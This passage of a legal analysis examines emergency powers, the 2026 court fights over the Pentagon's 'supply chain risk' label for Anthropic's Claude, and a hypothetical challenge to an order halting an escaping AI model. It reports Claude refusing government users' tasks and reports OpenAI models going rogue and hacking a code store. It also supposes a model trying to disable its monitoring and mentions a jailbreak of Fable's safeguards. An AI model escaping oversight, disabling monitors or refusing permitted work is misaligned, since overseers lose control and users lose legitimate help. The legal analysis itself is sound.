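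The department based the first Campbell order on a shortage, citing the risk of high demand in summer 2025. By January 2026 it had also issued orders for an oil and gas plant in Pennsylvania and four more coal plants. According to Kranz, keeping Campbell open for the first 90 days had a net cost of $53 million.

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental groups sued over the first Campbell order. The plant's owner, Consumers Energy, joined the case only to protect its right to recover the costs from customers. On September 11, 2026, long after the order had expired, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled unanimously against the department in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). It was the first court decision on the orders, according to *Trump Administration Loses First Court Case Challenging DOE Orders for Coal Plants*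 (2026), a statement from the environmental law group Earthjustice.

Judge Cornelia Pillard, writing for the court, did not treat "emergency" as a matter for the department to define. She held that the department must identify a risk of substantial harm from inadequate supply, and that the risk must call for immediate action "by DOE in particular, as opposed to by the states". She drew this from three things around the word:

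- The two preceding subsections let states and utilities plan together and ask for federal help, which suggests that Congress meant the emergency power as a last resort.
- States have controlled power generation for almost a century, and the Act preserves that control.
- The department had previously used the power for short crises such as blackouts caused by war or extreme weather.

On that reading, the circumstances described in the department's own order did not justify using the power. Michigan's regulators and the regional grid operator had approved the closure after years of planning, and had found that new sources would more than replace the plant's output. The court held that the sort of summer risk the department described belonged to ordinary planning, which is the states' job, so it didn't have to find that the department had invented the risk.

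The government had a reasonable argument from the text. The section mentions a shortage of "facilities for the generation" of electricity, and such a shortage usually develops over years. The section also doesn't contain Pillard's requirement that the states be unable or unwilling to act. But if any gradual shortage could justify an order, the department could overrule a state's choice of power plants for 90 days at a time, almost whenever it wanted.

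The department tried to overturn the decision and failed in December (Howland, 2026, *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*). The ruling directly concerns one expired order, but the department will find the court's definition hard to avoid when it defends its other orders before the same court.

### Do concrete words restrain a president more?

The words "invasion" and "rebellion" have helped challengers because judges can use dictionaries, other statutes and two centuries of history to determine what they exclude. The border-wall court found no comparable guidance for "national emergency". The Campbell decision, however, does not fit this pattern.

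"Emergency" is as vague in the Federal Power Act as it is in the NEA, but the appeals court readily limited its meaning in the Federal Power Act, where the context is more specific. That act lists causes of an emergency, is part of a scheme that leaves most responsibility to the states, and has long been used narrowly. The NEA provides hardly any such context, and presidents have used it for everything from terrorism to trade deficits.

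Other differences between the cases may matter as much. An agency made the energy finding, and courts are used to reviewing agencies. The Guard and coal-plant cases also involved powers that normally belong to the states, and the states were suing. An emergency order about foreign property involves neither state powers nor state plaintiffs, so the Campbell ruling may not apply to IEEPA.

A concrete word in a statute also restrains a president only as far as judges are willing to examine the facts. Under Judge Rodriguez's approach, the Venezuelans won because the proclamation, taken as true, did not describe an invasion. A better-drafted proclamation could have described one by stating that a foreign government had sent an organised armed force. A judge who refused to examine whether that was true would have had to uphold the proclamation, even if the intelligence agencies believed it was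 false. The Portland trial is the best evidence that courts can examine the facts when they have to, but the disputed events there took place on a public street, where people could see them.

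## What happened when two courts reviewed a security finding about an AI company?

In 2026 two courts had to assess whether an AI company might cause its own model to fail the American military, a danger much harder to observe than a street protest. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of Defense (now calling itself the Department of War), had made two findings, under different laws, that Anthropic's Claude family of AI models was a "supply chain risk". A federal district court in California struck down one finding in August, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other in September.

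The findings were made under two procurement laws that let the government keep a supplier out of sensitive computer systems. Neither law requires an emergency or allows officials to shut a model down. But the findings worked much like an emergency certification, because they gave extra powers to an official.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare,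 in which a model could select and attack targets without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Hegseth thought no supplier should be able to veto lawful military operations, and in January 2026 he ordered officials to put the clause in every AI contract.

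Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to agree. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the designation and that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

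The following week, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, wrote a four-page risk memorandum dated March 2. Hegseth made his formal determinations the next day, and the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth relied on section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers military procurement, and section 4713 of title 41, which covers federal procurement generally. Both required him to find in writing that excluding the supplier was necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. Other differences between the laws affected the outcome.

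| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
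| Advance notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it | Required, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
| Where to sue | Federal district court, under the APA | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. The California case was broader because it also covered the president's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. The D.C. Circuit case covered only the section 4713 exclusion.

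The two courts also issued opposite interim rulings. AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* reports that on March 26 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked all three measures before her, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". The government appealed but did not request an emergency stay. It removed the "stigmatizing labels" covered by her order and took steps to let agencies and contractors keep using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

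On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 finding. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained vital AI technology during an active military conflict. But it agreed to hear the case quickly.

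### Can an honest refusal be a supply chain risk?

Michael reasoned in his memorandum that Anthropic's "unreasonably restrictive terms" would give the company an "operational veto", and that this met the definition in section 3252. Lin disagreed in her final ruling on August 27. She thought the words "adversary", "maliciously" and "subvert" described hidden acts such as hacking, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The Pentagon's own instructions from 2012 described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". She wrote that the definition would no longer limit the secretary at all if a supplier became a potential adversary by being stubborn or asking awkward questions.

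The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on September 25, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, gave the key words in section 4713 their broad dictionary meanings. He read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arrange, operate or control a product, and "deny" to mean decline to grant or allow its function. Under those definitions, a company that trains a model to decline certain tasks does both. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

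Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it meant deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She thought the legislative history showed that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors", not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion, she didn't reach the constitutional claims. President George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson and President Trump appointed the other two, so the judges did not divide by party.

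The majority has a respectable textual argument. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the earlier law had "an adversary", and it attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests that it deliberately did not require malice for the others. Data can also be extracted without malice.

But the dictionary meanings are broad. Under them, a software company that switches off a feature the customer hasn't paid for has also controlled a product so as to decline a function. CCIA, an industry association that had supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling treats open licensing terms as a security threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the reliance on a dictionary and argues that Congress's own statements about the law described a different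 kind of threat. On the majority's reading, the definition excludes few suppliers of AI, so the main limits on the secretary are the two other findings, on necessity and on less intrusive measures.

The courts disagreed about those findings as well. Lin found that Hegseth had offered only boilerplate on less intrusive measures. He had repeated the statutory phrase, but the record contained no discussion of any alternative, and his letters to Congress left out the explanation that section 3252 requires. The Pentagon could have used its ordinary procurement powers to stop buying Claude. The government replied that those powers would not deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor, but Michael's memorandum had not mentioned this concern.

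Katsas thought the secretary could reasonably prefer "a clean break" to the delay and uncertainty of examining every possible use of Claude by each of the Pentagon's main contractors. That is a sensible reason for a broad exclusion, at least if the risk is real.

### Remote access or training?

In his memorandum, Michael mainly feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He described a "black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden backdoors.

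Anthropic answered with sworn statements from its chief science officer and its head of public-sector work. They said that once Anthropic has delivered a model to the Pentagon's systems, the company cannot access the model, alter it, shut it down or see what users type. The model doesn't change by itself. Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before anyone uses it.

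The government offered no evidence against this, and its account changed. In a declaration of March 17, Michael said that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In another declaration a week later, he dropped the claim about shutting it off and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer the government said that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin concluded that the only remaining concern specific to Anthropic was that the Pentagon did not trust it.

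The appeals court focused on how Anthropic trains Claude. Katsas wrote that the company "encodes restrictions into Claude", for example to stop it from helping to make biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also trains the model on a written "constitution", whose principles include respect for privacy and political freedom. A supplier with that much influence over a model's behaviour can build its preferences into the next version without needing a back door. The Pentagon could avoid this by never updating the model, but Katsas wrote that it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

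He had pressed the same point at the hearing in May, saying that even setting aside the "kill switch", the model "is unpredictable", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

These two accounts of the technology are compatible, because Anthropic can be unable to change a model already in use and still have great influence over the next one. The important question is whether the Pentagon's own tests would catch a problem before it installs a new model. Lin noted that testers try each model on the kinds of tasks the Pentagon plans to use it for, that the Pentagon decides when to install a new one, and that the government had produced no evidence that the tests were inadequate.

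Her reasoning is convincing on the claim that Anthropic might secretly sabotage Claude, for which nobody had any evidence, but less so on unintended refusals. No set of tests can cover everything that happens in a war, and a model trained to value privacy might refuse a lawful surveillance task that nobody had thought to test. But every company that trains a model shapes its behaviour this way, so the Pentagon's case for singling out Anthropic had to rest on how the company had behaved.

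The courts also drew different lessons from the few incidents available. Katsas wrote that Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". Lin examined one such incident, which happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the one for national security users, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

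The other incident involved the January 3, 2026 operation in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to media reports in the court record, Anthropic raised concerns about Claude's role with Palantir, a defence contractor. The majority treated this as a dispute that left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin pointed out that the record did not show what the Anthropic executive had questioned or any attempt to stop the use. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The majority's inference is possible, since a commander might reasonably worry about a supplier that asks questions during an operation. But a single conversation, which Anthropic said the Pentagon had misunderstood, is weak support for it.

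### Notice before or after?

Nine days before Lin's final ruling, the D.C. Circuit decided a similar dispute about notice. In *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense* (2026), the Pentagon had put Hesai, which makes laser sensors for vehicles, on a public list of "Chinese military companies". As Lin's order recounts, the court held that due process applied because the label damaged the company's reputation and made it ineligible for some government contracts. The government must warn the company first, disclose the unclassified evidence and let the company reply in writing, unless it shows a particular need for urgency. A general appeal to national security is not enough. The court had applied the same rule to terrorist designations since 2001, and the rule resembles the one in *Ralls*, the case about the Chinese-owned company near a military base.

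Hesai won only on procedure, so the court sent the decision back to the Pentagon without cancelling the designation.

Lin held that Anthropic should have had the same chance to respond. The company knew the Pentagon disliked its terms, but it learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. With notice, it could easily have corrected the mistake about remote access. She saw no urgency, since the Pentagon controlled when new models went into use. Secrecy didn't prevent notice either, because the government filed its entire record in public.

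She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own rules. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who is responsible for research and engineering, wrote this one while negotiating with the company he was assessing. He said that a reorganisation had given his office the job, but did not say that anyone had amended the regulation.

Section 4713, the statute at issue in Washington, normally requires notice before an agency acts, but the agency head may delay it if an "urgent national security interest" requires immediate action. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the need to move quickly justified hearing from Anthropic afterwards, so it rejected the due process claim. Anthropic (2026) told the court that it had received the determination itself only on March 19. The Pentagon sent its supporting material that day, Anthropic responded, and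 Hegseth refused on June 3 to change his mind. The majority saw no reason to think that the same arguments would have succeeded earlier, so it held that any breach of the statute's notice rule was harmless.

Anthropic pointed out an obvious weakness in the case for urgency. The Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while forbidding its contractors to use Anthropic as a subcontractor. On March 4, the day after the determinations, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." A long phase-out doesn't entirely disprove urgency, because an army may need time to replace a tool and still have good reason not to depend on it more heavily. But that would better justify an immediate pause on new contracts than a finding that the company was dangerous, issued without a few days' notice.

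The harmless-error ruling is practical, because sending a case back achieves little if the official has already considered the objections and rejected them. But it also means that officials risk little by skipping notice. Hegseth had announced in February that his decision was "final", and by June he was defending it in two courts. An official in that position is less likely to be persuaded than one who has not yet committed himself. The *Hesai* court had refused to presume that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference.

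### How much do officials' posts matter?

Anthropic argued in both courts that Hegseth had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its public criticism. Both courts agreed that the company's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech and that the measures were serious enough to count as retaliation, but they disagreed about what had caused them.

Lin relied heavily on what officials had written. The president had called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance", "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". She found it significant that they announced the punishment on social media before the formal process had begun. The memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen.

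Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without it. Lin held that it had not. She also found that the security rationale appeared to be a pretext, citing the Supreme Court's census decision:

- Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.
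- Michael finished the memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the result.
- The record contained no documented supply chain concern from the years when the Pentagon and Anthropic had worked together.
- In April, while defending the designation, the government was discussing sensitive work with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was offering for cybersecurity.

The D.C. Circuit gave the posts little weight. Katsas wrote that such "rhetoric seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether executive action is lawful, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The approach resembles the one in the travel-ban case, where the Supreme Court considered the president's statements but upheld his order. Katsas added that even Hegseth's post was mainly about the contract, because it demanded access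 to Claude for every lawful purpose.

Katsas found the timeline more persuasive. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had responded by giving it a large contract. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon went on negotiating. It acted only when Anthropic finally refused the clause. *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026), a March post on the legal blog Dorf on Law, had drawn a similar distinction, arguing that the refusal may be principled but "is not speech". But it added that a language model is partly built out of expression, so an order to make a custom version might raise its own free-speech claim.

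The timeline is good evidence that Anthropic's general views did not cause the exclusion. It doesn't separate the effect of the refusal from the effect of the public statement announcing it, because Amodei did both on the same day. In California, the government also weakened the contractual explanation by arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter a model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin took this as a concession that the company could not have avoided exclusion by signing. The government could answer that the refusal revealed Anthropic's willingness to impose its own judgment.

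The scope of the measures helps explain why the courts reached different results. A disagreement over battlefield use is a plausible reason to remove Claude from military systems, but a poor reason to ban it from housing and personnel agencies or to forbid a defence contractor from selling Anthropic office furniture. The government admitted that no statute authorised the ban on commercial dealings and did not try to defend it. Lin considered all of these measures together, which made it more convincing that they were meant as punishment, while the D.C. Circuit considered only the narrowest measure.

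In California, Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that the president's order was beyond his powers, because under *Dalton* exceeding a statute is not in itself a constitutional violation. The loss made little practical difference, because she could still use free-speech and due process grounds to stop agencies from carrying out the order, without issuing any order against the president.

### When has an official earned deference?

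Both courts said they owed the Pentagon deference on national security. Lin found that even "maximum deference" could not justify upholding a finding made without an articulable basis for suspecting covert sabotage. The D.C. Circuit accepted the secretary's prediction because the court found "ample support" for it, and held that weighing the risks of a new technology was his responsibility.

The best defence of the D.C. Circuit starts from how limited the power is. The government was choosing what to install in its own military systems, where it has always had wide freedom, and Anthropic could still sell Claude to almost everyone else. People might die if the military wrongly trusts a supplier whose system refuses an order in combat, whereas a wrongly excluded company loses money. Nobody can reliably predict how a future model will behave, so a court that demanded proof would in effect make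 the military wait for a failure. Voters can also hold a president, unlike a software company, responsible for military decisions. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government, adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

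This is a strong argument for letting the Pentagon stop using Claude, which Lin's ruling also allowed, but a weaker one for the label. Anthropic estimated that the measures Lin reviewed would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue and cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. Congress also attached conditions to the power, and they would barely limit it if a contract dispute were enough to satisfy them.

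Courts could instead make deference depend on whether officials had used the expertise that justifies it. A judge would ask who had assessed the risk, whether they understood how the system worked, what evidence they had examined, and whether they had reached a view before their superior announced the conclusion. The judge would not need to decide whether Claude was safe.

The March finding would do badly on that test. The contract negotiator wrote the assessment instead of the official named in the regulations, it came after the announcement, and the government later stopped defending its central technical claim. The refusal to reconsider in June might do better, because by then Hegseth had Anthropic's response. Michael's office also had a reasonable claim to know more about AI than the intelligence office did. The test would encourage officials to write longer memoranda without necessarily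 thinking harder. But the usual reason for deference is that officials know more than judges, and the test fits that reason better than a rule that gives the same weight to any assessment labelled "national security".

### Where the cases stand

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel's reading gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicted with earlier rulings and with Lin's.

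The court had not ruled on the petition by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare.

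In California, Lin cancelled Hegseth's directive and the section 3252 designation, granted a permanent injunction, and refused even a seven-day delay. The government's appeal of her March order was already before the Ninth Circuit, but both sides had asked that court to wait for the ruling in Washington. Unless a higher court intervenes, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own supply chain under section 4713, but the government may not enforce the wider bans.

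## Could an AI emergency certification be contested in court?

A company could challenge an AI emergency certification in court. It would have a better chance arguing that the law didn't authorize the order than arguing that its model was harmless. No court has decided such a case, so the example below is hypothetical.

Suppose the president certifies that an unreleased model is escaping its operators' control, declares a national emergency and invokes IEEPA. The president orders the model's American developer to stop a training run and shut down the cluster of linked machines running the model. The cluster is in Ohio, the company's owners are all American, and nobody outside the company has used the model. The company says nothing has escaped and sues the next morning.

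The order plainly injures the company, so the company has standing to sue. Because the president signed the certification, the company can't challenge it under the APA. It would instead sue the officials who enforce the order and argue that they are acting beyond any legal authority or violating the Constitution.

Something fairly close to this happened on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide within hours, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The department seems to have used export-control law, which needs no new emergency declaration. It lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic chose to work with the government instead of suing, according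 to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), so no judge reviewed the order. Other developers might make the same choice, since they depend on the government's goodwill in many ways.

### Does the threat come from abroad?

The company's best claim is that IEEPA requires a foreign threat, and this one isn't foreign. The company trained its model in Ohio and still keeps it on its own machines. A judge could decide this claim by comparing the certification with the statute, while assuming that everything in the certification is true.

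The statutory test is where the danger comes from, so the government would not address that test by replying that the danger might spread abroad if the model copied itself to servers there.

A better reply relies on how presidents have used IEEPA before. When the main export-control law lapsed, they kept its controls in force for years by declaring an emergency over foreigners' unrestricted access to American goods and technology. On that theory, the foreign buyer is the source of the threat even though the goods are American. A president could similarly cite the risk that a foreign government would get hold of an escaped model. That risk would be a good reason to ban exports of the model but a poor reason to stop a training run in Ohio, because the president may use IEEPA's powers only to deal with the threat he has declared.

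A certification written in a hurry might not mention a foreign connection. Government lawyers could add one later and would probably find something, such as attempts by foreign hackers to break into the company. The Supreme Court has never said how large the foreign part of a threat must be to count as "substantial". A lenient judge could accept a weak connection, but "substantial" would then exclude very little.

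### Can the president halt domestic computing?

The company next argues that no law lets the president turn off its machines. IEEPA's reach here depends mainly on whether a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest" in them. If the Act applies, its wording favors the government, because the president may "prevent or prohibit" any "use" of the property. The tariff ruling is therefore of limited help to the company, since the Supreme Court rejected a tax that was missing from the Act's list of powers, which does include prohibition.

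The company could still quote the Court's description of those powers. As the Congressional Research Service notes, the majority said they allow "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". A developer training a model it has never sold is not obviously either kind of actor.

But courts have read "any interest" broadly. In 2002 a federal appeals court in Chicago let the Treasury freeze the assets of Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity, because foreigners stood to benefit from its money. The government could argue that a foreign investor or lender has a similar interest in a developer's machines. The hypothetical company has no foreign owners, but many large AI developers have foreign investors and would have to answer this argument.

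Other emergency laws don't fit much better. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close facilities for "wire communication", but only during a war or the threat of one. The company's internet connection might count as such a facility, but the processors doing the training probably wouldn't.

The government could also claim that the Constitution itself lets a president act in an emergency. Goitein notes that modern presidents have increasingly made such claims and that the Supreme Court has given little guidance on them, beyond saying that Congress may limit presidential powers when it acts within its own powers. The company would say that Congress did so by confining IEEPA to foreign threats. The government would answer that Congress has said nothing about runaway AI and so hasn't prohibited the president from acting. *Dames & Moore* once helped the government's side, because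 the Court upheld the suspension of Americans' legal claims against Iran even though IEEPA's text didn't authorise it, but the majority in the tariff case called that decision "exceedingly narrow".

If the model were attacking hospitals at that moment, a judge might well accept that the president could stop it, much as a president may repel a sudden attack. But that reasoning would more easily justify turning off the cluster for a night than keeping it off for three months.

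The major questions doctrine would probably help the company too. Stopping one training run is a smaller action than imposing a worldwide tariff, but the government would be claiming that IEEPA, a law from 1977, lets it stop any computation in the country, and no president has used the law that way.

### Is the emergency real?

The company's lawyers would be wise not to rely on proving that its model is under control, though this is probably what its executives would most want to prove. Courts have been very reluctant to question the facts behind an NEA declaration, and even under Justice Holmes's modest test, the company would have to show an obvious mistake.

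The June dispute shows how hard that would be on the first morning. According to Rozenshtein, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks said a trusted partner had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, that could help make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic said the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which could also be found with other public models. A judge would have needed technical evidence to choose between these accounts. The judge in the hypothetical would have even less to go on, because only the company's staff have seen the model.

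A claim that a model is escaping is also no longer far-fetched, so few judges would want to dismiss one as imaginary. In July 2026, OpenAI admitted that its models had gone out of control in an "unprecedented" way and hacked into a major store of computer code (Ted Lieu's office, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026).

The company could make the argument more cautiously by accepting the president's facts and disputing only whether they amount to a threat to national security. If the certification described a model that had tried to disable its monitoring inside a sealed test, the company could say that a failed attempt in a laboratory wasn't yet such a threat. Judge Rodriguez did this with the Alien Enemies Act when he assumed that the proclamation's facts were true and still found no invasion. The argument would be difficult to make about a threat, though,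 because the word covers things that haven't happened yet.

The claims about legal authority avoid most of these problems, as they did in the steel, student-debt and tariff cases. Those claims need little evidence, and a court can decide them without saying that the country is safe.

But if the company wins, it may restart the machines, whether the court ruled on authority or on the facts. A judge who feared the model might therefore look hard for a reading of the statute that kept the machines off, or might leave the order in place during the case. So the argument about authority would help the company most if the danger looked doubtful, even though the argument didn't formally depend on the danger.

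### Notice, speech and property

The government normally has to give notice and a chance to respond before it deprives a company of property, but courts have long made an exception for emergencies. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court held that the city could seize and destroy food it considered rotten without a hearing first. In a closer precedent, *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), the Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately, partly because the operator could get a prompt hearing afterwards. Officials had to answer a request for temporary relief within five days.

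The company would therefore probably lose if its only complaint was that nobody had warned it that night. *Ralls* and *Hesai* suggest it would have a good claim to see and answer the unclassified evidence within days, and that claim would get stronger the longer officials delayed. But winning would give the company only a hearing, after which officials could still confirm the order.

The free-speech claim is weaker. Some courts have treated computer code as expression, and a developer could argue that stopping a training run prevents the developer from creating something expressive. But the order isn't aimed at any message, and none of the model's output has reached the public. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed New York to close a bookshop because of prostitution on the premises, and held that the First Amendment didn't prevent the closure just because the shop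 sold books. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the justices unanimously upheld a law requiring the Chinese-owned video app to change owners or close in the United States. They gave considerable weight to the government's security predictions, even though millions of Americans used the app to speak.

The claim becomes much stronger if officials seem to be punishing the company for its views, as Judge Lin found in the Anthropic case. There is some evidence of this for the June order. Rozenshtein notes that Hegseth publicly celebrated it and that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on rival models with comparable abilities. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026), a post on the blog of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and so puts protected expression at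 risk. That concern is more pressing when officials dictate what a model may say than when they turn one off.

If the company claimed that the shutdown took its property, it could at best win compensation. A close precedent favours the government. In 1942 officials closed American gold mines so that their workers and equipment could go to more essential industries. The mine owners sued for compensation and lost in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), because the government had not taken possession of the mines or used them. By contrast, when the government took over a coal mine during a wartime strike, the Supreme Court made it pay for the losses. A developer would therefore have a better case if officials seized the cluster or ran their own tests on it than if they ordered the company to leave it off. To bring a takings claim, the company would also generally have to accept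 that the order was authorised, which is in tension with its main argument.

### What if there is a foreign connection?

Suppose foreign hackers have stolen the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and are running a copy abroad. The threat now has a foreign source, so the company loses its best claim. But the cluster in Ohio is still American property. Turning it off also does nothing about the stolen copy, so the company could argue that the order doesn't "deal with" the threat. The company's case would be much weaker if the hackers were still using the cluster.

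Foreign ownership helps the government meet the property condition but does less to establish a foreign threat. If a Canadian company owned the developer, the president could easily show a foreign interest in the cluster, but he would still have to explain why a model built in Ohio was a danger from Canada. If a hostile government owned the developer, most judges would probably accept the explanation readily. The president might also force a sale under the foreign-investment law, whose findings courts can't review, but a sale would take far too long to stop a runaway model.

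IEEPA also protects the exchange of information across borders. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington blocked an attempt to use the Act to ban downloads of TikTok, because the Act does not let presidents restrict "informational materials". A developer might use that exception to challenge a ban on publishing its model's weights, but it probably wouldn't help against an order to stop training.

### Could the Defense Production Act fill the gap?

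Hegseth threatened in February 2026 to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its model. Using it to stop a model would be nearly the opposite use. Title I lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize government contracts, and "allocate" materials, services and facilities for national defence. Title III lets him pay companies to produce more.

Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the Mercatus Center, argues that the Act exists to secure supplies, and that President Biden exceeded it in 2023 merely by requiring AI developers to report on their models. Part of her objection is that Biden was acting on speculative future dangers. That would help the company less in the hypothetical case, where the president says the model is escaping now. The Act's definition of "national defense" also includes protecting critical infrastructure, which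 may be "physical or cyber-based". The government would find it harder to answer her point about supply, because stopping a training run doesn't supply anything.

The government would rely on the president's power to "allocate" facilities as he "shall deem necessary or appropriate". Wartime officials used similar powers over scarce resources to close the gold mines. But closing the mines released workers and equipment for other industries, whereas an order that leaves a cluster idle doesn't allocate it to anyone. The government could avoid this objection by assigning the machines to defence work, which would end the training run without shutting down the cluster. It couldn't requisition them under the Act, because Congress let the original power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

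The Act may not be available. Most of its powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The administration was still using at least one part in October, when the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million in Title III funding for refineries. That doesn't establish that Title I, which a shutdown order would need, was also in force. The company's lawyers would check this first, because the Act has lapsed before, most recently in the autumn of 2025.

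The Act has no general bar on judicial review. It exempts its regulations from the APA's rule-making procedures but leaves the APA's separate chapter on judicial review in place. If the president delegated the order to the Commerce Department, the company could demand the department's reasons and its record. The court would probably examine the meaning of "allocate" closely and defer to the government on whether the order was necessary.

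### What if an agency or expert panel makes the finding?

An agency finding would usually be easier to challenge than a presidential one, but export control is an exception. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the probable basis for the June letter, exempts decisions made under it from the APA's provisions on judicial review. A company would be left with much the same constitutional and ultra vires claims it has against a president.

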